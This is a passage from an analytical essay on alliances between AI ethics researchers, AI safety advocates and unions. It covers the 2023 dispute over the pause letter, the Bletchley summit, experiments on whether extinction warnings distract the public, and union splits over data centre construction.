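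The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper over which Gebru had left Google, to support its opening claim that such systems could pose profound risks. "Stochastic parrots" is the paper's term for language models, which it argues string together plausible sentences without understanding them. Gebru was furious and, NDTV reported, wrote that the people behind the letter had cited the paper to support nearly the opposite of its argument. Her co-author Emily Bender wrote that the risks had never been about AI being "too powerful" but about people concentrating power, reproducing oppression and polluting the supply of information.

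The paper's four authors answered together on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The quarrel takes its name from a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted on his blog: "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, one of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Reuters also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

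The Future of Life Institute replied the same day in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, it answered "Absolutely not" and named discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and concentrated economic power. It pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for action by the US Federal Trade Commission on misleading claims about AI, and it called present and future harms "not mutually exclusive challenges". It said that readers who thought human-level AI was hype did not need to change their minds, since existing systems were already growing more powerful and criminals could misuse them.

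Benford's three kinds of dispute make this exchange easier to understand. The two sides disagreed about the problem. The letter described a race that nobody controlled, while its critics saw companies making profitable decisions for which they should answer. They disagreed much less about the remedy. The critics wrote that they agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations and had proposed some of them first, such as labels that help people tell synthetic media from real, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The letter also called for audits and for companies to be liable for harm, which people in AI ethics had wanted for years. Mitchell objected to the pause itself on the grounds that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

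The wording did more damage than the demands. The institute saw "digital minds" as a vivid phrase, which it could have cut without losing much. The critics counted the phrase among the harms, because it encourages people to think there is somebody inside the machine, and so to blame the machine. That part of their objection holds however capable AI becomes. Better wording would probably not have won their signatures, though, because they also distrusted the institute. They associated it with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in moral decisions.

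Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. A statement this short can collect signatures from people who agree on little else. But it names no culprit and no remedy, and critics noticed who had signed it. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that AI is not a tsunami, and that if it causes existential worry, perhaps people should put the brakes on. She quoted Bender, who compared the signatories to villains in the *Scooby-Doo* cartoons, shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias.

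Some people refused to choose a side. In June 2023 Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed a statement on AI harms, which VentureBeat covered in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's *Blueprint*, shared the statement and cited an expert group she belonged to, which held that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention". Gebru, at least, could sign alongside AI company employees when the text began from harm that people could already document.

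### What each camp holds against the other

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (December 2023) sets out the complaints of two camps, which it calls Ethics and Alignment while warning that both labels are caricatures. People in AI ethics complained that safety researchers belittled their expertise, and that companies had fired people for raising present harms and then invested heavily in safety research. They thought the safety camp had an unfair advantage in recruiting students and placing sympathisers in government. They also thought its science was careless because its advocates did not explain how AI would kill everybody. Some thought the concern about extinction reflected class interest, since extinction is the one AI harm the rich could not escape.

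Safety researchers complained that their critics dismissed the possibility of uncontrollable AI without an argument. If that possibility is real, they argued, working only on bias seems futile. They resented having their worries called a fetish, a religion or a descendant of eugenics. Some said that speaking up had invited mockery and hurt their job prospects.

Surprisingly few of these complaints are about AI. The paper identifies one main substantive difference, which is how likely each side thinks AI is to escape human control. It also describes safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people to justify ignoring that possibility. Such questions were ordinary in the researchers' own circles, but their hosts felt interrogated. The paper omits some of its references to protect the people involved.

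Disagreement about how likely extinction is explains much of the talk about distraction. Hardly anyone who calls extinction a distraction believes it has a one in ten chance of happening within a few decades, and most safety researchers would drop the subject if they thought the chance was negligible. The usual labels, present harms and future harms, hide this, because the camps disagree about how much proof a danger needs before it deserves attention. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that "X distracts from Y" is often a disguised contest for status between groups. He may be right about some people, but the argument won't reconcile the camps, and the paper counts it among the dismissals that people in AI ethics resented.

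A person who takes extinction seriously can still object to its filling the whole agenda. Unions made that objection in the autumn of 2023.

### Bletchley

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, the Trades Union Congress, the campaign groups Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, and more than 100 other organisations and individuals published a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories, who included the American AFL-CIO and Amnesty International, called the summit a closed event that had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people through dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and biometric surveillance.

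The government had anticipated the complaint. It said that its focus on misuse and loss of control was not meant to minimise bias, misinformation or mass automation, which existing international processes and each country's own laws could deal with better. This argument has some merit, because a summit suits dangers that cross borders, while a tenant whom software has wrongly refused a flat needs a domestic court. But the government was referring workers to domestic law after publishing a policy paper in March that proposed no new AI legislation for the time being.

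Three of the summit's four round tables on risk dealt with dangers close to the safety camp's concerns, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The final declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed, mentioned bias and privacy but concentrated on the most capable models. By contrast, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked in a speech in London on 1 November whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm cuts him off from his health plan. In Snow and Benford's terms this was frame extension, though a safety researcher might complain that it made "existential" meaningless.

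By Benford's test, the Bletchley dispute was only to a small extent about the remedy. The unions did not object to testing powerful models. They wanted a place at the meeting and a law on AI at work. Benford's scheme has no category for disputes over who gets to attend. But organised labour's main demand is a say in how employers introduce AI, so its exclusion was hard to separate from the substance of the dispute.

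### Whether warnings change what the public worries about

"Distraction" can mean that warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms, push those harms out of the news and off the political agenda, divert money and jobs, or benefit AI companies. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false, so evidence against one doesn't refute the others.

The claim about the public has had the most careful test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.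 In the February experiment, 3,000 Americans then rated how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and seriousness. In the later experiments, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May and 4,800 Americans in June, they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

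The catastrophic headlines did what one would expect to views on catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The question that matters for the distraction argument is what they did to ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after catastrophic headlines | Probability of a result this large by chance, adjusted for the number of tests |
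|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one of those is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh is a drop in perceived impact in May, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance and is the only sign of distraction. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Chance is therefore the most likely explanation. But half the people in the May experiment were British and nobody in June was, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

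People rated immediate harms more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the experiments to argue that people who worry about one AI danger tend to worry more about the others. The February result fits that view, but the later results are too weak to establish it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

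The experiments don't test much of the distraction argument. Participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, read a few headlines and answered immediately, so the results cannot show what a year of such coverage does. More importantly, participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor has to choose which one to put on the front page. The critics of 2023 were mostly complaining about editors, officials and donors. The experiments also measured concern rather than action, which later experiments measured more directly.

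### The press and the political agenda

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public weighs risks, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". That autumn Joy Buolamwini warned that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones shifts resources and legislators' attention.

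Google search trends from 2023 mostly don't show such a shift. Searches for AI ethics and for algorithmic bias were more common after the spring's wave of extinction coverage than before it, by 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations. Searches for Bender, Gebru and Buolamwini stayed about level or rose. But ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general, which could hide a loss. A regression that allows for this general interest finds that searches about existential risk had mostly no detectable effect on searches for present harms and the people who work on them. Among the exceptions, a rise of one standard deviation in existential-risk searches went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright, and with rises of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 for Bender. The method assumes that nothing else drives both kinds of search, which is surely false, and "copyright" covers much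 more than AI. These figures also measure only what the public looked up, not how much space newspapers gave to each danger.

American policy in 2023 gave little support to the charge of distraction. President Biden's October executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and privacy, although few bills of any kind became law.

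Britain is a better example for the critics. The agenda at Bletchley was short, and the safety camp's subjects took up most of it. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The stated reason was national security, and extinction had little to do with it. Still, an organisation that grew out of the 2023 summit now had a remit that excluded one of the AI ethics movement's central concerns. But in early 2024 a House of Lords committee had called fears for human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did accept that catastrophe was possible.

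The distraction argument holds only in some settings. Talk of extinction seems to have crowded out very little in bodies that can add subjects freely, as Congress can with bills. But one concern can easily displace another when somebody sets a short agenda or a narrow remit, and a coalition would do well to agree beforehand what its members will ask for in those cases.

### Money and posts

Grant records from 2023 show no sign that money left AI ethics for AI safety. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November ten American foundations promised a combined total of more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and the public interest. Foundations take months to decide,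 so the August grants may reflect earlier opinion, but a collapse in ethics funding should still have left some trace.

One reason may be that the two camps mostly had different donors. The Ford and MacArthur foundations funded AI ethics, while Open Philanthropy, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was the largest donor to AI safety. If nobody had worried about extinction, Moskovitz's money would probably not have gone to audits of face recognition.

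The critics have a stronger case on government jobs. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. No comparable programme placed people from AI ethics or the unions. The fellowships added safety staff without pushing anyone out, so "distraction" is not quite the right word. But a senator's office with one AI adviser hears mostly about what that adviser thinks is important. *Don't slip into binary thinking* records that safety people sometimes dispute that there is any imbalance of resources, but that is hard to argue in the case of congressional staffing.

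### What companies gain

Warnings of extinction can benefit the companies that build AI. They make the work sound important to recruits, support investors' belief that the products will be immensely powerful, and can help justify rules that established firms can afford and newcomers cannot. The *Don't slip into binary thinking* paper accepts all three points and adds that well-meaning academics can end up serving corporate interests when they repeat the warnings. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the criticism from the viewpoint of poorer countries, arguing that talk of existential risk in rich countries drives investment in the digital economy at the expense of people elsewhere, and that the usual Western list of immediate harms does not describe those people's situation properly either.

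Evidence on how companies behave is mixed. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to the US Senate that powerful models require licences, and two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. In June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of its AI Act. An executive who wanted to look responsible without accepting much regulation would act this way, but so might one who sincerely feared his technology and disliked a particular law.

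Other AI companies found it more useful to argue that warnings of extinction were a distraction. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of the public's attention. That November Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, warned that speculative predictions about the future could crowd out more immediate challenges. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have required safety testing against catastrophic harm. Their opposition is some evidence against the claim that talk of doom brings the industry favourable regulation.

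A company's gain from a claim has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Drug makers profit from illness, but people really do fall ill. The gain still matters to potential allies, who want to know whose side the speaker is on. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, some people in AI ethics would support building bridges if safety advocates acknowledged that talk of extinction benefits technology companies and so contributes to the harm they do, whether or not the danger is real. Safety advocates could concede this without changing their minds about the danger, though conceding it would be harder for those who work at the companies.

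## Checking whether interests allow an alliance: pipelines and data centres

An AI safety group can admit that its warnings help technology companies without dropping any of its demands. Other disagreements are harder to resolve, because one partner would lose work or money if the other succeeded. No rewording of the case for the Equal Rights Amendment, for example, would have kept those union members in the National Organization for Women.

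A coalition builder can often tell whether a disagreement is about wording or interests by changing one at a time. If the other side comes round when she describes the same proposal differently, the disagreement was about wording, and if they come round only when she changes who gains and who loses, it was about interests. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) describes a case in Maine that came close to the second test. Unions there supported a Democratic bill to study possible restrictions on data centres, but withdrew their support in 2026 after lawmakers added a temporary ban on building new ones.

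She can also list what each organisation's members do for a living and predict its position from that alone. If the predictions are nearly always right, a better slogan won't achieve much. American unions and environmental groups, which have been forming alliances and falling out for half a century, are a good test case.

### The Laborers and the Keystone XL pipeline

The United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club, a large conservation organisation, founded the BlueGreen Alliance in 2006 to campaign for jobs in clean industries. The Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA), which represents construction labourers, joined in late 2008. A few months later, according to Laskow's *Labor Pains, Evergreen*, LIUNA's president, Terry O'Sullivan, told a conference that unions had for too long let corporations "hold a gun to our heads" and make them choose between jobs and the earth. This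 was frame bridging as Snow and Benford describe it, and it lasted about three years.

Keystone XL was a planned pipeline to carry crude oil from Alberta's oil sands into the United States. The Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, both members of the Alliance, campaigned against it. On 18 January 2012 the Obama administration refused it a permit, and the Communications Workers of America, a telephone and media union in the Alliance, praised the decision. LIUNA left the Alliance two days later. In LIUNA's statement (LIUNA, 2012), O'Sullivan called the divide among unions "as deep and wide as the Grand Canyon". Construction unemployment was 16 per cent, and he said the pipeline was a lifeline to his members.

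He did not reject the Alliance's description of the problem. He praised its director, Dave Foster, and pointed out that LIUNA had backed tighter limits on carbon emissions than other unions or the Obama administration. The Alliance itself had taken no position on the pipeline, according to a Daily Kos post from the time that quoted Politico. The work on offer had changed since 2009. Laskow writes that the climate bill had failed and the money from the government's recovery programme had run out. The phrase "green jobs" still had appeal, but few Laborers had such jobs.

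The Steelworkers, the Communications Workers, the Service Employees, the Auto Workers and the American Federation of Teachers all stayed. O'Sullivan criticised the unions opposing the pipeline for having no jobs to gain or lose on it, but whether a union had jobs at stake is also a fair test of the prediction. Most of the unions that stayed had little at stake, while LIUNA had a lot, although the project was small by national standards. In 2014 the State Department estimated that building the pipeline would take about 3,900 workers for a year and that running it would take 50. Nearly all the construction jobs would have gone to members of a few unions, while the benefit of leaving the oil in the ground would have been spread thinly over the whole world.

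Brian Obach, a sociologist, studied relations between unions and environmentalists in five states for *Labor and the Environmental Movement* (2004). He thought cultural differences between graduates and manual workers were a weak explanation for such splits, and put more weight on law and organisational structure. A union has a legal duty to represent the workers in its bargaining units and depends on their dues. Its leaders can take up a cause that doesn't harm members, but they will struggle to justify one that puts members out of work. An environmental organisation whose supporters only donate has much more freedom. Obach also found that "coalition brokers", people with ties to both movements, made cooperation easier. Foster was one, since he had been a Steelworkers official before he ran the Alliance, and the Laborers thanked him when they left it.

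Kenneth Gould, Tammy Lewis and Timmons Roberts were more pessimistic about big national alliances in *Blue-Green Coalitions* (2004). At the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, Teamsters had marched beside environmentalists dressed as sea turtles, but less than two years later the union lobbied for oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. The three saw better prospects for alliances between unions and groups that fight pollution where working people live, because they share neighbourhoods and often an opponent. That seems right for a chemical plant that poisons both its workers and the town, but it fits data centres badly, because nearby residents and the people who want to build often oppose each other at council meetings.

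### Just transition

If conflicting interests prevent an alliance, people can try to change those interests. In the early 1990s Tony Mazzocchi, an official of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers, proposed that the government pay the wages of workers who lost their jobs to environmental rules while they studied or looked for other work. American soldiers had received similar support, with tuition and living costs, after the Second World War. Mazzocchi also compared his proposal with the Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic sites, and argued that workers deserved at least as much as dirt. The idea became known as just transition. Its principle is that when the public gains from closing a plant, it should bear the cost, so that the plant's workers have less reason to defend it.

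Compensation can work when the money is certain. Germany's 2020 laws set 2038 as the end date for coal power, promised up to €40 billion to the coal regions, and gave older miners and power-station workers an income until their pensions began. American unions have had worse experiences. They nicknamed the federal programme for workers displaced by imports "burial insurance", and some of their leaders have called just transition an invitation to a fancy funeral. A promise of compensation changes people's interests only if they trust whoever makes it. The Laborers' union had joined the BlueGreen Alliance when the federal government was promising green construction work, but most of that work did not appear.

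### What data centres are worth to the building trades

Data centres offer construction workers much more than Keystone XL did. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that builders in the United States put a record $6.5 billion into them in July 2026, and more than $133 billion over two years. By October, spending had risen to an annual rate of $105 billion, or nearly $8.8 billion a month, according to official figures charted in *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). These sums cover only the buildings, which Axios (2026) puts at roughly a fifth of the total cost.

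Other construction work is scarce, so an electrician who turns down a data centre job may not find work elsewhere. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, calculated in *July Nonresidential Construction Spending Growth Entirely Due to Data Centers* (2026) that, without data centres, nonresidential construction spending in July was at its lowest since September 2023. In October, the chief economist of another builders' association said that other projects were "being held back" (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*).

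Union officials interviewed for *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) described how much their members now depend on data centre work. It accounts for at least 40 per cent of the hours that building trades members work around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half for the electricians' local in Washington, DC. A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union, the UA, says it has members on over 90 per cent of American data centre projects, but the Associated General Contractors suggested that only about a third of data centre construction is union work, as in commercial building generally.

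North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of 14 construction unions, agreed with OpenAI in March 2026 to train apprentices together. In April NABTU (2026) announced the first project labour agreement with the company, covering the Stargate campus in Michigan. Such an agreement sets the terms for everyone working on a site. Microsoft has a similar training partnership with the federation, and Google gave $10 million to a union-backed programme for electricians. These deals resemble just transition in reverse, because companies are paying to give workers an interest in construction. The companies can do this without waiting for legislation.

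In May, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any data centre ban. When Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey backed a national moratorium in July, the plumbers' union president, Mark McManus, wrote to oppose it, according to UA's *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026). Plautz reports that union opposition also helped defeat state bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania. Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator in Colorado, added tax incentives to her data centre bill to win the unions over. They still opposed it, and she withdrew it days before the session ended.

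### The unions' case for building

Their simplest argument is about jobs, and critics answer that the jobs are temporary. Jason Shedlock, who leads the building trades council in Maine, replied that "the construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs". He is right about his own members, who move from site to site, but this also means they need another data centre after this one. A union that has doubled its apprentice classes therefore has a stake in the data centre boom continuing, not just in a single project.

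Another argument is that residents do better by bargaining than by refusing. Rob Bair, president of Pennsylvania's building trades council, told Levy that communities should decide what they need and ask companies for it, whether that is changes to the plans or millions of dollars for schools. In Colorado, a labour coalition said that Kipp's clean energy requirements could drive construction into Wyoming, where data centres might run on fossil fuels. The electricians' union also points out that towns give up tax revenue when they ban data centres. Some union leaders add that the United States must beat China in AI. This puts them at odds with Liz Shuler, the president of their federation, who has called the race reckless, and even more with people who think the race itself is the danger.

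McManus gave Levy the argument most likely to trouble a coalition builder, that if his union called for a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built". O'Sullivan had said the same about the oil sands in 2012, and Canada did go on to produce much more oil from them. McManus may be right that his members could not stop construction by refusing to work, since other workers would take many of the jobs. But he leaves out unions' influence on state legislation. Kipp said her bill was never going to pass without labour's support. If unions can block a restriction, they have some responsibility for how much gets built.

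Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* quotes Faiz Shakir, chief political adviser to Bernie Sanders, arguing that good short-term union jobs are a poor bargain if they lead to the loss of many long-term jobs. His objection is strong if AI destroys jobs on a large scale, which is not yet visible in employment figures. Even then, the electricians who gain and the office workers who lose would be different people in different unions, so the total effect on the working class gives neither group a reason to change its mind.

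### Unions that build nothing

Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), argued in September that labour should unite against building data centres because of the technology they make possible. He was responding to Don Slaiman of the electricians' Washington local, who had written that people who like streaming films and banking online should support data centres. Mills Rodrigo describes both articles. Turner's union represents clerical and professional staff. AI can often do their tasks, and few of them do the electrical work that data centres require.

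His position is what one would predict from his members' work. The same method does well on the other unions whose views are on record in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) and elsewhere:

| Organisation | What its members have at stake | Position on a national moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians (IBEW) and plumbers (UA) | Construction work now | Against |
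| National Nurses United | AI in hospitals; no construction work | For |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Monitoring and displacement; no construction work | Its president wants a slowdown; no formal endorsement by June |
| American Association of University Professors | AI in universities; no construction work | For |
| OPEIU | Office jobs that AI may take over | Its president opposes data centre construction |
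| American Federation of Teachers | AI in schools; a training academy that AI companies fund | Does not support one; wants safeguards |
| AFL-CIO, the federation that includes all of these | Everything above | Does not support one; wants union labour and companies to pay for power and water |

Members' jobs don't always explain a union's position. Teachers don't build data centres, and the professors' association affiliated with their union backs the moratorium. The AI companies' money for the teachers' academy, which Truthout puts at $23 million, may have influenced the union's position, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, said it was "deferring to the AFL-CIO within our big labor family". Both explanations concern the organisation rather than classrooms. Some members have objected to the partnership itself. Lois Weiner, a teacher union activist,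 told Truthout that leaders made these decisions without an informed debate among members.

At the federation's convention in June, delegates adopted a resolution that data centres should use union labour and that technology companies should pay their share of energy and water costs. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, thought it fell short. Shuler had already said that setting workers against communities was "a false choice", using the phrase to explain why no moratorium was needed. The AAUP, the professors' association, says it also rejects a "false choice" between good union jobs and democratic oversight of technology. It uses the phrase to explain why it supports a moratorium. A coalition could therefore adopt the phrase without agreeing on whether to support one.

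Seattle's labour council, MLK Labor, took a more promising approach in its *Resolution on Data Centers and AI* (2026), which treats data centres and AI as separate issues. Delegates adopted it after the mayor and city council had announced support for a one-year moratorium. They asked the city to develop good standards for data centres on labour, the environment and energy costs, and to find ways to reduce AI's harm to workers. They cited local pipes, installed with help from building trades unions, that carry waste heat from a data centre to an office tower. The resolution takes no position on the moratorium, which is probably why electricians and people who fear for their jobs could both accept it.

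### What the neighbours object to

While unions argued, other Americans quickly turned against data centres. In a September 2025 Heatmap poll cited by Brookings, 44 per cent supported building them and 42 per cent were opposed. In March 2026, Gallup found 71 per cent opposed and 27 per cent in favour of a data centre "in your area" to support AI, as Jones (2026) reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. That month the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49 per cent opposed, rising to 61 per cent by July, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). The large gap between the two March polls is presumably due largely to how each worded the question, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

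Voters also went against development in 46 of the 47 local measures on data centres decided in 2026 by 13 November (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Ten states voted on 41 of these measures on 3 November, and 21 were in Ohio, where several towns banned data centres outright (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where people voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. Its mayor, who opposed the stricter reviews, disputed that this was simply a vote on data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Because campaigners collect signatures where they expect to win, the ballots are better evidence of how well opponents are organised than of what the average American thinks.

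It is harder to say how much they have stopped. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (McGuireWoods, 2026) reports more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions and $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed. But the same $64 billion appeared in a 2025 report by Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, for the period from May 2024 to March 2025. Most of it was for projects that had only been delayed. That report also counted 142 local groups in 24 states, and both numbers are surely out of date by now. National construction spending keeps setting records, but this is weak evidence that opposition has failed, because builders are spending on projects that officials approved a year or more ago, and New York's statewide moratorium, the country's first, dates only from July.

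When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the resources the centres use, with water and energy at 18 per cent each. Sixteen per cent mentioned pollution, including noise, and about a fifth each mentioned quality of life and economic costs such as higher bills. Worries about AI itself made up most of the remaining answers. Organisers heard similar concerns on doorsteps. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter in northern Florida says that almost every conversation came round to utility bills and data centres.

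AI may matter more to opponents of data centres than they say. Seattle's labour council notes that data centres were generally not controversial before AI. Gallup found only 53 per cent opposed to a nuclear power station nearby, though many people would expect it to be less welcome than a data centre. But these findings could also reflect the fact that data centres draw electricity from the grid instead of adding to it, and that the new ones are far larger than the old. The Michigan campus is planned for 1.4 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. The polls cannot settle the question, but I think AI makes people less willing to put up with the water use and the bills, and few would turn out against a data centre for fear of AI alone.

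In *Mobilising against two existential threats*, the sociologist and activist Bello (2026) argues that data centres give climate campaigners and opponents of AI a concrete target to mobilise against locally. He reports that residents of Oton in the Philippines got a project cancelled by questioning the developer at a public meeting. The alliance he describes would hold as long as the shared demand is to keep data centres out of the area. It would come under strain when a company offers to build its own power supply, recycle its water and cut residents' bills. Many neighbours could reasonably accept that offer, but it would do nothing for people who fear for their jobs or for humanity.

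The overlap with the consent frame is stronger. Mahoney reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the November measures. He traces the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that objected to the lack of public oversight of Elon Musk's xAI facility as well as to its pollution. One Wisconsin community now requires a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Under such a rule, a union can still campaign for a yes vote.

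### Who gains and who pays

In several states, building unions have supported rules on data centres once legislators included wage standards for their members. Pennsylvania's governor and union leaders drew up standards that include prevailing wages and at least 200 construction jobs per project. In California, local electricians gave early support to a bill that would speed up permits for data centres that meet environmental and labour conditions. This approach doesn't always work, as Colorado shows, but these cases suggest that unions and neighbours can bargain over how companies build in a way that they can't over whether to build at all.

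Before writing any joint statement, then, a coalition builder could put these questions to each possible partner:

- If the demand succeeded, who among your members would lose work or money, and how soon? A construction ban could cost an electrician her next job within months, while a rule that employers must bargain before they introduce AI would cost her nothing.
- What else could those people do? The Laborers left the BlueGreen Alliance when one construction worker in six was unemployed, and might have been more patient in a boom.
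- Who pays for your organisation's programmes? A training grant need not decide a union's policy, but partners will want to hear about it from the union before they read about it in a newspaper.
- Who could make up the loss, and would the people who bear it believe them? A company can sign a labour agreement this year, while a just transition depends on legislators who may lose the next election.
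- What would you settle for? A resident may accept lower bills and a union a contract for the site, and anyone who opposes the technology itself should know this before she lends them her mailing list.
- What will you do in your own name? The BlueGreen Alliance stayed neutral on Keystone XL and lost the Laborers anyway, because the Sierra Club had not.

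## Choosing a frame the groups can share: the right to know, consent and human control

Partners with compatible interests still need a shared description of the problem. Their leaders can often agree on one quickly, but many other people have to believe it too.

### The frame pyramid

The sociologists David Croteau and Lyndsi Hicks explained the difficulty in a 2003 study of a homelessness coalition. They pictured a coalition's frames as a pyramid, with individual members' frames at the bottom, their organisations' in the middle and the coalition's at the top. They called the pyramid consonant when each level fits the one below it. The wording can differ, but a nurse has to recognise her own complaint about AI in her union's campaign, and her union has to recognise its campaign in the coalition's.

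A misfit between the top and the middle is easy to see, because an organisation refuses to sign or walks out, but one lower down can go unnoticed for months. A union might sign the letter and send its president to speak at the launch, while hardly any of its members call their legislators, because they never thought of the issue that way.

Endorsing a shared frame is riskier for union leaders than for the heads of advocacy groups. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Unions and Environmentalists Can Work Together* points out that people join environmental groups because they share the group's purposes or enjoy the other members' company, and AI safety groups recruit in the same way. Someone who joins PauseAI already has a view about AI, whereas a lorry driver may belong to the Teamsters only because her employer has a contract with them. The head of a safety group can therefore sign a sentence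 about human extinction at little risk, but a union president who signs it has to persuade the members afterwards.

### Linking frames or adopting one

A coalition can link its members' frames and leave each of them as it is, or it can adopt one broad frame for everybody.

Linking the groups' separate complaints is quicker. In Boston, a coalition of unions, community groups and environmentalists worked to get safer cleaning products into the public schools. Custodians could support this to protect their own health, and environmentalists to protect the environment. In *School custodians and green cleaners*, Senier, Mayer and colleagues partly credited "bridge builders", people who could talk to all sides. The drawback is that every new partner adds another complaint to the list, and the public has trouble remembering any of them. Each partner also has to tolerate the others' claims. A sceptic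 in AI ethics would have to join a campaign that warns about superintelligence, even if nobody asked her to repeat the warning.

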